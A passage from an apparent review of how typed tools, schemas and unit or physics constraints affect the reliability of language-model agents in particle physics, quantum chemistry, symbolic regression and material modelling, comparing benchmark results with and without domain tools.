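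Checks on results can catch errors that nobody anticipated in the inputs, but only after the program has used the computing time, and someone still has to act on the warning. When GRACE compared three designs for a muon detector, one measure of spread for another particle, the pion, was 1.93 in the cylindrical design, compared with 0.04 and 0.18 in the other two. The agent noted that this was odd but did not investigate. Hill and Ryoo do not know whether the shape of the detector or a fault in the simulation caused it.

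GRACE also changes some unacceptable inputs. Its simulation of light can exhaust the graphics processor's memory, so the tool caps particle energies at 5 MeV. If the simulation still crashes, the tool halves the energy and runs it again. It logs every change, and Hill and Ryoo warn users to take the restricted range into account. Changing an input is riskier than refusing it, as the microscope server described earlier did when it rejected a tilt of 95 degrees and forced the agent to choose a new angle. A simulation run at a lower energy than requested can finish normally, and someone who does not read the log may mistake the result for an answer to the original question.

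### Restricting which step may follow which

Valid calls can still be made in the wrong order. In HEPTAPOD, the agent may call any tool at any time, and it discovers a missing step only when a later tool cannot find its input. *El Agente Gráfico* prevents many such mistakes with typed execution graphs, which define the permitted next steps and the types of input each step takes.

Bai and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the agent had to predict a molecule's pKa in water, a measure of how readily the molecule gives up a proton. The software first found the molecule's most stable shape. A language model called the controller then received a summary of the request, the result so far and the input schemas of the steps that the graph allowed next. It chose to calculate the molecule's vibrations and filled in the inputs for that step. If these inputs had been invalid, the software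 would have returned the error to the controller for correction.

The prediction requires an energy that depends on the molecule's vibrations, which also show whether the software has found a stable shape. At a stable shape, all vibrational frequencies are real numbers. An imaginary frequency means that the molecule could lower its energy by changing shape, so a step in the graph adjusts the shape and sends it back for another round of optimisation. In a study of a dye in two solvents, one of the ten shapes that the agent submitted went through this step before the software calculated how it absorbs light.

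The graph also keeps large numerical results away from the language model. The arrays that describe a molecule's electrons pass from one step to the next in the computer's memory, so the model cannot miscopy them and does not have to process thousands of numbers.

However, the graph does not fully determine the order of steps, because the controller may end the run after any step if it judges that it has met the request. For example, it could find a shape and stop without calculating the vibrations that would test that shape. In the acidity task, the controller had to identify the vibration calculation as necessary.

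Bai and colleagues distinguish structural validity (the data have the declared form), procedural verifiability (someone can check the steps against a written protocol) and scientific validity (the evidence answers the research question). Their system's schemas enforce structural validity, and its record of each run supports procedural checks. Scientific validity still requires knowledge of the field and comparison with experiment.

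### How an interface can fix conventions

Many errors in theoretical physics come from mixing conventions. Textbooks differ on the signs in the formula for distances in spacetime, on how to normalise the mathematical objects that describe electrons and quarks, and on many smaller matters. Each convention is correct if used throughout, but a calculation that combines two of them can be wrong. A computer algebra program will not detect the error, because it only manipulates the symbols it receives. Language models are trained on texts that use all of these conventions, often without stating which.

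Menzo and colleagues built Diagrammatica to take most of these choices away from the agent. In their example, a scalar (spinless) particle of mass M decays into a fermion and its antiparticle, each of mass m. Fermions include electrons and quarks. The interaction has two coupling strengths, scalar g_S and pseudoscalar g_P. The aim is to find the decay width Γ, which is larger when the particle decays faster.

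The calculation has six steps:

1. Write down the amplitude, an expression that describes the interaction.
2. Square it and sum over the possible spins of the two fermions.
3. Evaluate the resulting product of matrices.
4. Replace the momenta with expressions in the masses.
5. Multiply by a factor that accounts for the possible directions and energies of the products.
6. Simplify.

The result is

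Γ = (M/8π) · β · (g_S²β² + g_P²), where β = √(1 − 4m²/M²)

and β is the speed of the fermions as a fraction of the speed of light.

Only the first step depends on the particular process. The others are mechanical, but Menzo and colleagues estimate that an agent writing them as free-form code makes about 15 choices that depend on conventions. One is the sign of m in step 2. The sum over the antiparticle's spins contains −m, which is easy to confuse with the +m in the fermion's sum.

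A sign error here can be hard to detect. With the wrong sign, the factor β² moves from one coupling to the other, and the bracket becomes g_S² + g_P²β². The units are still correct, and a test with massless fermions also passes, because β = 1 and the two formulas agree. For a Higgs boson that decays into bottom quarks, β² is about 0.998 and the error is only 0.2%, much smaller than the 2% gap that Menzo and colleagues report between the correct formula and the accepted value. But if M is 100 GeV, m is 40 GeV and only the scalar coupling is present, β² is 0.36, and the wrong formula gives a width 2.8 times too large.

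In Diagrammatica, the agent fills in a diagram specification, a short structured description of the process, instead of writing this algebra itself. For this decay, it states that one spin-0 particle goes in, two spin-½ particles come out, and all three meet at a vertex with scalar and pseudoscalar couplings. It picks the vertex from a list of 20 types. Diagrammatica then generates a script for FeynCalc, an established package for such calculations, and always uses the same conventions. The agent can give the masses and couplings as numbers for a rough estimate, or leave them as symbols for an exact formula.

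#### The estimated gain

Menzo and colleagues express the benefit as a reduction in uncertainty, measured in bits. If an agent chooses option i with probability pᵢ, its uncertainty is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. For n equally likely options this equals log₂ n, which is one bit for two options and about 3.3 bits for ten.

They assume that each of the 15 choices in free-form code has 10 to 30 plausible alternatives, or roughly 3 to 5 bits, for a total of 45 to 75 bits. The diagram specification leaves 3 to 5 fields with about ten allowed values each, for a total of 10 to 17 bits. If the agent gets each choice wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, they estimate the chance that the free-form code contains no error at 0.95¹⁵, or about 0.46. At an error rate of 2%, the chance is about 0.74.

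They do not make the same calculation for the diagram specification. The last column of the table applies the 5% error rate to both methods.

| Method | Choices | Uncertainty (upper bound) | Chance of no error at 5% per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form code | About 15 | 45–75 bits | 0.46 |
| Diagram specification | 3–5 | 10–17 bits | 0.77–0.86 |

With four fields, the chance of no error is 0.95⁴, or 0.81. This is clearly better than 0.46, but almost one specification in five is still wrong. To get 99% of specifications right, the agent would need an error rate of about 0.25% per field. The gain in this calculation comes entirely from making fewer choices. Fixed lists may also make each choice easier, which would raise the chance above 0.81, but Menzo and colleagues do not measure that.

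#### Weaknesses of the estimate

The 5% error rate is an assumption, and it is inconsistent with the figures in bits. Those figures are upper bounds that apply only if the agent considers all the alternatives equally likely, in which case it would be right at most one time in ten. An agent that is right 95% of the time, and spreads its errors evenly over the other options, has about half a bit of uncertainty per choice. Over 15 choices, that is 7 or 8 bits, not 45 to 75. The number of choices still favours the diagram specification, but the larger totals overstate a competent model's uncertainty.

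Uncertainty is also a poor measure of error, because an agent that makes the same mistake every time has no uncertainty. Park and colleagues' battery simulations came close to this, with the same wrong option in 99 of 100 scripts.

The figure of 0.46 also depends on errors being independent. If an agent that gets one convention wrong tends to get the others wrong too, its errors cluster in fewer scripts, and more scripts are free of error. With 15 choices and a 5% error rate for each, the chance of no error could be as high as 0.95, if all the errors fall in the same scripts, or as low as 0.25, if no script contains more than one. The figure does not account for any testing and correction by the agent, although the sign error above would survive some obvious tests.

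A better argument for the diagram specification is that it is easy to check. A physicist can read four fields in a few seconds and see whether they describe the intended process, whereas finding one wrong sign in a page of generated algebra can take as long as redoing the calculation. This advantage holds whatever error rate is assumed, provided someone reads the fields.

#### When a permitted choice is the wrong one

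Menzo and colleagues write that every value the specification allows "maps to a valid physics choice", and that this eliminates the silent errors of free-form code. Their own test shows the limits of that claim. They asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to derive formulas for all the basic decays of one particle into two. Whenever the decaying particle was a fermion, the agent listed an antifermion among the products, where a physicist would normally expect a fermion. The mathematics allows both, so Diagrammatica computed what the agent had specified, but a decay from a fermion to an antifermion breaks a rule that holds for all the familiar decays in the Standard Model. Because the agent made the same choice each time, the test also shows that such choices can be far from independent.

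The problem appeared when the agent compared its formulas with known decays. A top quark decays into a bottom quark and a W boson, but the agent entered a bottom antiquark instead. The tool for rough estimates rejected the diagram because the charges did not balance. The top quark's charge of +2/3 equals the sum for a bottom quark (−1/3) and a W boson (+1), while a bottom antiquark (+1/3) and a W boson add up to +4/3. Menzo and colleagues acknowledge that the agent would otherwise have carried the mistake forward silently. A check on charge alone would miss the same mistake with a neutral fermion, since the particle and its antiparticle both have zero charge.

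The interface also doesn't specify at least one convention. To calculate the Higgs boson's decay width into bottom quarks with the formula above, the user has to set g_S to the quark's mass divided by a constant of the Higgs field. Many textbooks define the coupling as √2 times this number. The formula accepts either value, but using the textbook value doubles the width.

Asking the user is another way to catch a permitted but mistaken choice. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Framework for BSM Model Building*, a language model also fills in a few fields for each new particle, while ordinary code does the algebra. If the user's description is incomplete, the program shows its interpretation and waits for confirmation before it builds the theory. For example, the user may not have said whether a particle is a scalar or a fermion, or whether a charge is positive or negative. The schema allows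 either choice, but the resulting theories are different.

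## Constraints built into the search for equations and models

When an agent calls a tool, it chooses the inputs for a calculation whose equations are largely fixed. Other systems have to find the equations, so a constraint limits which models they can propose and therefore which discoveries they can make.

### Searching for a formula

Ordinary curve fitting starts from a formula with unknown numbers, such as y = ax + b, and adjusts a and b to match the data. Symbolic regression searches for the formula as well, by combining variables and constants with operations such as addition, division and cosine. The program stores each candidate formula as a tree. In the tree for v₀ + x/t, the plus sign is at the top, v₀ is on one branch and the division is on the other, with x and t below it.

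Tenachi, Ibata and Diakogiannis (2023), in *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints*, calculate that choosing each of a formula's 35 symbols from 15 options gives up to 1.5 × 10⁴¹ candidates. Most of these have inconsistent units, so a program that avoids them has far fewer to search.

In *AI Feynman* (2019), the physicists Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark describe a program that removes units before searching for an equation, by combining the variables into ratios that are pure numbers. Newton's law of gravitation, for instance, has nine variables if the gravitational constant, the two masses and all six coordinates can vary. AI Feynman reduces them to six ratios, such as m₂/m₁ and x₂/x₁, and any formula built from these has consistent units. The review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) reports that AI Feynman recovered all 100 equations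 in a set from the Feynman Lectures on Physics, compared with 71 for an earlier program, Eureqa.

Tenachi and colleagues object that the ratios also discard useful information. A search in the original variables can rule out subtracting a length from a mass, but a search over ratios allows m₂/m₁ − x₂/x₁ because both terms are pure numbers. If the ratios don't lead to a solution, AI Feynman returns to the original variables, and then nothing keeps the units consistent. For one problem it gave arcsin(0.169e^(−3.142m+w)) as the formula for an energy, where m is a mass and w a velocity.

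Removing units is still a common method. *Interpretable Activation-Selection Neural Networks for Symbolic Regression of Parameter-Dependent Hamiltonian Eigenvalues* (2026) first searched directly for formulas for a quantum system's energy levels, but most of the results had inconsistent units. The researchers therefore divided every energy by one of the coupling strengths and searched again.

### Pruning the tree as it grows

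PhySO, a program by Tenachi and colleagues, applies unit constraints while it writes each formula. A small neural network chooses one symbol at a time, starting from the top of the formula's expression tree. Before each choice, the software works out which units that position requires and blocks every symbol that could not produce them, just as constrained decoding blocks tokens that would break a schema.

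Suppose PhySO is looking for a velocity and may use +, /, cos, a known velocity v₀, a length x and a time t. It could reach v₀ + x/t as follows:

1. The whole formula must be a velocity. This excludes x and t on their own, and also cos, which always gives a pure number. The network picks +.
2. Both sides of a sum must have the same units, so the left side must be a velocity. The network picks v₀.
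3. The right side must also be a velocity. The network picks /.
4. The top of the fraction can have any units for now, because the bottom can compensate. The network picks x.
5. A length divided by the unknown must give a velocity, so the unknown must be a time. The network picks t.

These six symbols can form 27 formulas of up to three symbols: three single variables, three cosines, three cosines of cosines, nine sums and nine quotients. Only v₀, v₀ + v₀ and x/t have units of velocity. With up to five symbols there are 411 formulas, of which 14 have units of velocity, so the share falls from 11% to 3%. (Tenachi and colleagues give 268 and 6 for the same symbols, so they presumably leave out some redundant forms.) Five of the 14 are roundabout ways of writing v₀, such as x/(x/v₀), and unit rules can't remove them.

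Because PhySO chooses one symbol at a time and limits the length of its formulas, it can reach a dead end where no legal symbol can complete the units before the limit. Tenachi, Ibata and Diakogiannis (2023), in *Physical Symbolic Optimization*, report that PhySO typically discards about 90% of its formulas for this reason early in training. They therefore also give the network the required units, so that it learns to avoid dead ends. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) instead checks the whole formula tree at once. Every unit rule is a linear equation in the exponents, so the program can solve the equations together and reject impossible trees before it fits any numbers.

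### How much the unit rules help

Tenachi and colleagues tested the parts of PhySO separately on six physics formulas, with noise-free data and five runs per formula. The table shows how often each version found the exact formula, on average and for one formula describing the density of dark matter around a galaxy.

| Version | Average of six formulas | Dark-matter formula |
|---|---|---|
| Full PhySO | 100% | 100% |
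| Unit rules enforced, but units not shown to the network | 63% | 40% |
| Units shown to the network, but rules not enforced | 47% | 100% |
| Network without units | 37% | 100% |
| Random choice with unit rules enforced | 37% | 20% |
| Random choice | 23% | 100% |

Using units raises the average success rate from 37% to 100%, but neither enforcing the unit rules nor showing the units to the network is enough alone. The dark-matter formula is an exception, because random choice always found it, and enforcing the rules without showing the units to the network cut the success rate to 40%, or two of five runs. Tenachi and colleagues explain that this formula is simple enough to find without help, and that such restrictive rules can slow the search. A correct constraint can therefore still hinder a search, although five runs per formula is a small sample.

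On a larger test of 116 textbook equations, PhySO found the exact formula for 58.5% of them from noise-free data. A similar program without units found about 42%, under slightly different conditions. When Tenachi and colleagues added 10% noise, PhySO found more than 53%, while a later version of AI Feynman found 0.7%. Many wrong formulas can fit noisy data well, so a rule that excludes some of them regardless of fit is more valuable than it is with clean data.

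Unit rules have little effect when the variables are already pure numbers. Tenachi and colleagues used PhySO to find, from observations of exploding stars, how the expansion rate of the universe depends on redshift, which has no units. Its search produced the formula from standard cosmology but ranked simpler, better-fitting formulas above it, including one with a logarithm. All of them had consistent units. Tenachi and colleagues did not conclude that standard cosmology is wrong, because they had used only one kind of evidence, with too many nearby stars.

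#### Searches guided by language models

Unit rules seem to matter less when a language model proposes the formulas. In *Iterated Agent for Symbolic Regression*, Song, Cai and colleagues (2025) had language models write a short physical rationale and then a formula, over many rounds. They tested the system on 120 textbook equations with and without an automatic unit check.

| Noise | Recovered without unit check | Recovered with unit check |
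|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 0.1% | 80.0% | 74.2% |
| 1% | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| 10% | 71.7% | 69.2% |

The check lowered recovery slightly at every noise level, by seven equations at most, but it made the search faster on noisy data. At 10% noise, the time to solve three quarters of the recovered equations fell from 10 rounds to 3.5.

Song and colleagues suggest that the written rationales already provide most of the benefit of a unit check. The prompt also listed every variable's units in both versions, so the experiment compares stating units with enforcing them. These textbook equations were probably in the language models' training data, and the models may recall some of them. The result is therefore weak evidence of how useful unit checks are when the law is unknown.

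*SymbolicLM* (2026) compared a language model trained with the meaning and dimensions of the variables to one trained without them. With this information, exact recovery of formulas rose from 42.97% to 43.75%, which would be one extra formula in a test of 128, but the numerical fit became slightly worse.

In *InsightSR* (2026), a language model infers a variable's units from the problem description if the data don't include them, and the search then enforces those units as a constraint throughout. This extends unit rules to poorly labelled data, but a wrong guess could exclude the correct formula.

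### Libraries of scientific parts

Units restrict how symbols combine, but a combination with consistent units can still be implausible as a mechanism. In the early 2000s, Pat Langley, Will Bridewell, Ljupčo Todorovski, Sašo Džeroski and their colleagues developed inductive process modelling to use knowledge about which mechanisms are plausible. A scientist writes a library of processes, such as growth, death and predation, and specifies what kinds of things can take part in each process, which terms it adds to the equations, and what range its parameters can have. The program then assembles processes into models, fits their parameters and compares the models with the data.

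Suppose P is the amount of plankton and Z the number of animals that eat it. A predation process subtracts aPZ from the rate of change of P and adds eaPZ to that of Z, where a is the feeding rate and e the efficiency with which food becomes new animals. The two terms always appear together, so the program cannot propose animals that eat plankton without reducing it. If the library has two forms of plankton growth, two of predation and one of animal death, and a model includes at most one form of each process, there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible models. A scientist can read each one as a statement about the ecosystem.

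The Automatic Statistician, which Zoubin Ghahramani and colleagues developed in the 2010s, applies the same idea to data that vary over time or space. Its parts are kernels, functions that specify how strongly the values at two points should be related. One kernel describes smooth variation, another a repeating pattern, another a straight-line trend. The program builds larger kernels by adding and multiplying, and a theorem guarantees that the result is a valid kernel. Four basic kernels form ten pairs, counting a kernel with itself, so there are 20 ways to add or multiply two of them. A linear kernel plus the product of a repeating and a smooth one describes a steady trend with a seasonal pattern that slowly changes shape. The program can translate such an expression into a written report because each part has a known meaning.

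Sparse regression uses a simpler library, a list of possible terms such as x, x² and sin x, and keeps the few that best explain how a system changes. Baig and Gillani (2026) write in *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* that "equations outside the library are structurally invisible" to such methods. Process libraries and kernel grammars have the same weakness.

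In *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models* (2024), Michael Li, Emily Fox and Noah Goodman had a language model write statistical models as programs. Other software fitted each program to data, and the language model then criticised the result and proposed a revision. This approach can express almost any model, but nothing in the programming language requires the two predation terms in a predator-prey model to appear together. If a physical rule matters, the language model has to follow it unprompted, or something else has to check that the program does.

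### Material laws from two agents

Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, measured how often a language model follows such rules. A constitutive model describes how a material responds to stretching, squeezing or shearing. They used a type of neural network that calculates the energy stored in the deformed material and differentiates it to obtain the forces.

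Such a model must satisfy nine physical constraints. For example, rotating a sample must not change its stored energy, and an undeformed sample must have no stored energy and no internal forces. Stretching an elastic material and returning it to its starting shape must not create energy. A correctly built network satisfies most of these constraints automatically, but a language model that writes the code can implement the design incorrectly and lose that guarantee.

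In the system of Tacke and colleagues, a language model called the Creator writes the network as a Python program. Ordinary software checks that the program runs and can learn from data. A second language model, the Inspector, then reads the code and judges whether it meets each of the nine constraints. If it finds a violation, it returns the code with an explanation. After the Inspector approves a model, the Creator has two attempts to improve the fit, and the Inspector checks each new version.

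Tacke and colleagues also wrote fixed numerical tests that check the constraints by trying each model on many deformations and rotations. They used these tests to determine which models were truly valid. The Inspector could run the tests itself in only one of the three set-ups, and was told to do so only when unsure.

The materials were human brain tissue, pig skin, real rubber and a synthetic rubber. With ten runs per material and three models per run, each set-up produced about 120 approved models. The table shows the share that passed all the tests.

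| Set-up | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Creator alone | 90% | 47% |
| Creator and Inspector | 95% | 60% |
| Inspector may run the tests | 93% | 83% |

Without an Inspector, about one in ten models from Opus 4.7, a leading model at the time, was physically invalid. Adding the Inspector made a difference of about six models out of 120, which could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger for Kimi K2.5, a weaker open-weight model, and most of its improvement came from access to the tests.

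The Inspector's judgement was often wrong. Of the models the Opus Inspector rejected without using the tests, 97% were valid. When the tests were available, it usually ran only one or two, and sometimes skipped a test because it was wrongly confident. Kimi tended to run either all the tests or none.

Running every test on every model and rejecting those that failed would have raised all these figures to 100%, because the same tests define success. Tacke and colleagues did not do this because they wanted to measure what the language models understood. For someone who needs a valid material law, automatic rejection is the better choice, and the Inspector is mainly useful for explaining failures to the Creator.

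Even then, 100% would not mean that every model was valid, because the tests cover only a finite sample of deformations and could miss a violation. Every model automatically passes one of the nine tests, which concerns changes of volume, because all the models assume constant volume. Another test checks a weaker condition than the one the Creator had to satisfy.

The valid models often fitted well. The best ones matched expert-designed networks on both rubbers. On pig skin, the best Opus model reached an average R² of 0.90 (1 is a perfect fit), compared with 0.83 for the experts' network.

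### Mechanistic models built one edit at a time

In *Are LLMs Ready for Neural-integrated Mechanistic Modeling?*, Guan, Datta and colleagues (2026) restrict how a model may change instead of which parts it may contain. Their system, NIMMGen, builds models that combine a neural network with equations describing a mechanism. In an epidemic model, for example, the network estimates the infection rate from data such as symptom searches, and the equations calculate how many people become infected.

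NIMMGen starts from a code template that fixes the inputs, outputs and parameter names, and the language model writes the rest freely. At each step, one agent proposes a single small change, which Guan and colleagues call an atomic refinement. In a disease model, for example, the change might add a group of people who are infected but not yet infectious. "Atomic" refers to the size of the change, and NIMMGen has no list of approved operations that changes must come from. A second agent writes the new code, the software trains the resulting model and measures its error on held-out data, and a third agent comments on the result. The system keeps every version in a tree, so it can return to an earlier one if a change does not help.

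Guan and colleagues tested NIMMGen on four infectious-disease datasets, three simulations of lung cancer and two sets of alloy strengths, mostly with GPT-4.1, now an old model. In one version of each task, the language model wrote only the mechanism, and in the other it also wrote the neural network. NIMMGen had a lower average error than HDTwinGen, a 2024 system that rewrites the whole model at each step, in all 18 comparisons, although some differences were small compared with the variation between runs. HDTwinGen's code ran without crashing 73% of the time on average, while NIMMGen's rates ranged from 84% to 99%.

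NIMMGen differs from HDTwinGen in both its small edits and its branching search, so these results support the combination but not small edits alone. A lower error and fewer crashes don't show that the mechanism is right. In one influenza run, the error on held-out data fell from 8.95 to 7.68 after a count of all infections to date was added. A simple running total has no effect on how a disease spreads, so the improvement probably came from another change in the code or from chance in training.

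Guan and colleagues checked that reducing contact between people lowered the predicted peak of an epidemic, but almost any model with an infection rate would pass that test. They acknowledge that they did not verify whether each part of a model has a physical basis, and suggest that future work could use a map of domain knowledge to define the permitted edits.

A conservation rule would be easy to add. In an epidemic model without births or migration, people only move between groups, so the changes in all the groups (including deaths) must add up to zero. In the equations that Guan and colleagues print for one of their comparison models, the changes instead add up to R, the number of recovered people, so the population grows by R at every step. This may be a misprint that isn't in the code, but an automatic check would catch the error in either place.

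### Hard and soft constraints

PhySO enforces its unit rules absolutely, whereas other systems only discourage violations. To state the difference, let E(m) be the error of a model m on the data, and let C(m) measure how far it violates a constraint, with C(m) = 0 for a model that obeys it. Then:

- a hard constraint minimises E(m) among the models with C(m) = 0;
- a soft constraint minimises E(m) + λC(m) among all models, where λ is a positive number that sets the penalty.

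A larger λ brings a soft constraint closer to a hard one.

In a model of a swinging pendulum, let k be the strength of friction. The constraint that energy is conserved requires k = 0, but the data fit best at k = 0.1. If the error in fitting the data is E = (k − 0.1)² and the penalty for violating the constraint is C = k², then applying the soft constraint by minimizing E + λC gives k = 0.1/(1 + λ), which is 0.05 when λ = 1 and 0.01 when λ = 9. The hard constraint gives exactly zero.

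The better answer depends on whether the friction is real. If the 0.1 is only noise, the hard constraint is right and the soft one leaves some false friction. If the friction is real, the constraint is slightly wrong, and the hard version excludes the true model however much data the program receives. The soft version gives a compromise that neither conserves energy nor matches the true friction, but more data can correct it. If E is summed over n measurements and λ stays fixed, the answer becomes 0.1n/(n + λ). With λ = 10, this is 0.05 after ten measurements and 0.099 after 990.

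The brain-tissue models of Tacke and colleagues show how a hard restriction can make accurate models harder to find in practice. Every model had to describe deformation through invariants, quantities that do not change when the sample rotates. For a material like brain tissue that has no preferred direction, the amounts of stretch along three perpendicular axes are an equivalent description in theory, but they make it much easier to capture the difference between pulling the tissue and squeezing it. The table gives R² for the best model from each language model and for an expert-designed network that uses stretches.

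| Test | Opus 4.7, invariants | Kimi K2.5, invariants | Expert design, stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Squeezing | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Shearing | 0.98 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Expert-designed models that use invariants perform about as well as the generated ones, so the restriction to invariants is a more likely cause of the loss than the language models. Both generated models passed the physical tests, which did not indicate that a better description was available. Tacke and colleagues did not try a soft preference for invariants, so their results do not show whether it would have avoided the loss.

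The grammar of SymLang, Baig and Gillani's equation-finding system, enforces both units and symmetries as hard rules, which remove 71.3% of candidate formulas on average before any fitting. They attribute most of this reduction to the unit rules. That is puzzling, because SymLang first converts all variables to pure numbers, which by Tenachi and colleagues' argument leaves unit rules with little to exclude. SymLang recovered the exact form of 83.7% of 133 test systems with 10% noise, 22.4 percentage points more than the next-best method. It also uses a specially trained language model, so this gain does not isolate the effect of the constraints.

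Some of SymLang's hard rules come from the data. If measurements depart from a certain mirror symmetry by less than 5%, the grammar blocks terms that would break the symmetry. This helps if the departure is noise, but if it is a real effect of 4%, the rule excludes the terms needed to describe it before SymLang fits any formula. For quantities that seem to be conserved, such as energy, SymLang uses a soft penalty and chooses its weight by testing predictions on held-out data. If a pendulum had friction, a strong penalty would make those predictions worse, so SymLang could choose a smaller weight.

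## What comparisons with free-form code have found

The most direct way to measure the value of typed operations is to give the same model the same task with and without them. In most of these experiments, the agent with domain tools can also write and run its own code. The experiments therefore measure what the tools add to free-form code, and only indirectly what an agent loses when it cannot write code.

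### A leptoquark search with and without domain tools

Menzo and colleagues tested HEPTAPOD on the leptoquark search described earlier, using GPT-OSS-120B in every run. In ten runs the agent had HEPTAPOD's domain tools and general tools for shell commands, files and Python, and in another ten it had only the general tools. To make the comparison fairer, the instructions for the second group gave the locations of the physics programs and short, tested examples of how to start them. A run passed if the reconstructed masses peaked within 10% of all three true values and the agent produced a plot.

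Seven of the ten runs with domain tools passed, and none of the runs without them did. If the tools made no difference, a gap this large would arise about three times in a thousand (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). With only ten runs, the success rate with tools could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

Much of the gap came from the format of the calls. Models usually write tool calls in JSON, a text format with strict rules for brackets, quotation marks and special characters. Without domain tools, the model had to fit whole scripts into a JSON field, and in nine of ten runs it broke the rules at least once. About half of these failures ended the run, even though the model had two chances to correct the call. With domain tools the arguments were short, so malformed calls occurred in only two runs and ended neither. The free-form agent was therefore also using a typed interface, one poorly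 suited to long programs, and might have done better writing its scripts as plain text.

Six of the runs without domain tools stopped before reconstructing any masses. The other four produced masses that failed the final test, as did all three failed runs with domain tools. The tools therefore prevented early stops, but only reduced the number of runs that finished with an unacceptable result from four to three.

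The tools also contained physics that the other agent had to work out. The prompt did not precisely define the mass to plot. The intended mass is the smaller of the two obtained by pairing each lepton with a jet so that the two masses are as close as possible. HEPTAPOD has a tool that reconstructs such pairs and returns a minimum mass.

### Results with newer models

Menzo and colleagues expected domain tools to improve success rates less for stronger models. *HEPTABench* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2026) reports two further experiments that partly test this. The table includes the original benchmark for comparison.

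| Task | Model | Passed with general tools only | Passed with domain tools added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leptoquark masses | GPT-OSS-120B | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Decays in a distant detector | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 | 3 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Decay formulas | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 of 80 | 63 of 80 |
| Decay formulas | GPT-5.5 | 80 of 80 | Not tested |

In the detector task, agents had to predict how many decays of a hypothetical particle a distant detector would record, for a range of masses and coupling strengths. They also had to find the weakest and strongest couplings that would give at least three decays. Each of the four models ran five times with general tools and five times with six typed operations added. A run passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, with most of the score based on agreement with a reference calculation.

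Without domain tools, the predicted numbers of decays typically differed from the reference by a factor of 1.3 to 9, depending on the model. With the tools, the difference was 2% to 5%, and the agents wrote less analysis code, by a factor of 1.8 to 4.4.

The coupling limits did not improve as consistently. For the lightest particle in the comparison, the weakest detectable coupling in the reference is 8.62 × 10⁻⁶. With domain tools, all ten runs of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 gave 10.6 or 10.7 × 10⁻⁶, about 23% too high. Opus 4.8 had a median of 8.62 × 10⁻⁶ with the same tools, so the error probably came from a choice that the tools leave to the agent and that both GPT models made the same way.

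Three features of the experiment may have favoured the domain tools. The tools came with written advice on simulating the collisions, which is useful expertise but not a typed operation. The GPT models, which ran in OpenAI's coding program Codex, had ignored the tools in preliminary tests, so Menzo and colleagues added an instruction to prefer the tools. The tools and the reference calculation also share part of their code history, so an agent that used the tools could reproduce a mistake they share and still score well. Menzo and colleagues checked parts of the reference by independent methods, which reduces this concern.

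The decay-formula task used Diagrammatica's diagram specifications. The agent had to calculate how fast a particle decays into two others and, in seven of the eight problems, give a formula. Domain tools raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate from 8% to 79%, but GPT-5.5 solved every problem with general tools alone. On the detector task, however, GPT-5.5 and the other strong models usually failed without domain tools. The gain seems to depend on whether the model can already do the task without domain tools, so stronger models may still benefit on harder problems.

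### El Agente Gráfico and its predecessor

Bai and colleagues compared El Agente Gráfico with their earlier system, El Agente Q, in which several agents divide the work. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to solve six university exercises in quantum chemistry. Gráfico's figures are averages over 120 runs, ten for each exercise at each of two levels of difficulty.

| | El Agente Q | El Agente Gráfico |
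|---|---|---|
| Score | 88.3% | 90.9% |
| Requests to the model per task | 168 | 9 |
| Model cost per task | $4.67 | $0.92 |
| Time per task | 1,827 seconds | 404 seconds |

The 2.7-point difference in scores is weak evidence, because people graded El Agente Q, while GPT-4o, a language model, graded Gráfico. They used the same criteria, but the change of grader could easily account for the difference.

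The savings of 80% in cost and 78% in time are much larger but have several possible causes. Bai and colleagues replaced the group of agents with a single main agent, introduced typed execution graphs, and kept large numerical results out of the model's text. A single agent needs fewer messages whether or not its operations are typed. The times also include the chemistry calculations, so differences in software or hardware could contribute.

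Changing the model affected the score more than changing the system. With GPT-5 in place of Sonnet 3.7, Gráfico scored 98.5% under the same judge and cost $0.17 per task. Even then, Bai and colleagues estimate only a 54% chance that three runs of the same task would all succeed.

Later models, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.2, also called Gráfico's general Python tool more often, but they used the quantum chemistry tool about as often as earlier ones. Bai and colleagues connect this to OpenAI's growing emphasis on coding. If the trend continues, typed operations will check a smaller share of what such agents do, unless designers restrict the Python tool as well.

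### When chemistry tools lower accuracy

Domain tools can also make an agent worse. In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on specialised tasks and exam questions, with and without a set of 29 tools that included chemical databases, programs that predict reactions and a Python interpreter. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude alone | Claude with tools |
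|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a molecule from its structure | 0 | 70 | 2 | 70 |
| Predicting a reaction's product | 12 | 78 | 22 | 80 |
| Planning a synthesis | 0 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| School and college questions | 80.5 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| College calculations | 60.7 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| Graduate questions | 40.5 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 45.9 |

The tools helped greatly where a program could do something the model could not. On exam questions, they lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons, even though the agent could have answered without calling any tool.

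A chemist who examined the GPT-4o agent's failures traced over 99% of the errors on the specialised tasks to the tools, mostly to neural networks that made wrong predictions. On the school and college questions, over 90% were reasoning errors, such as misapplying a fact or making the wrong final choice after a correct analysis. Yu and colleagues suggest that choosing tools and interpreting their output distract the model from the question, but they did not test this explanation. The models tested are now old, and current ones may handle the extra steps better.

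### Typed fields instead of a program's own syntax

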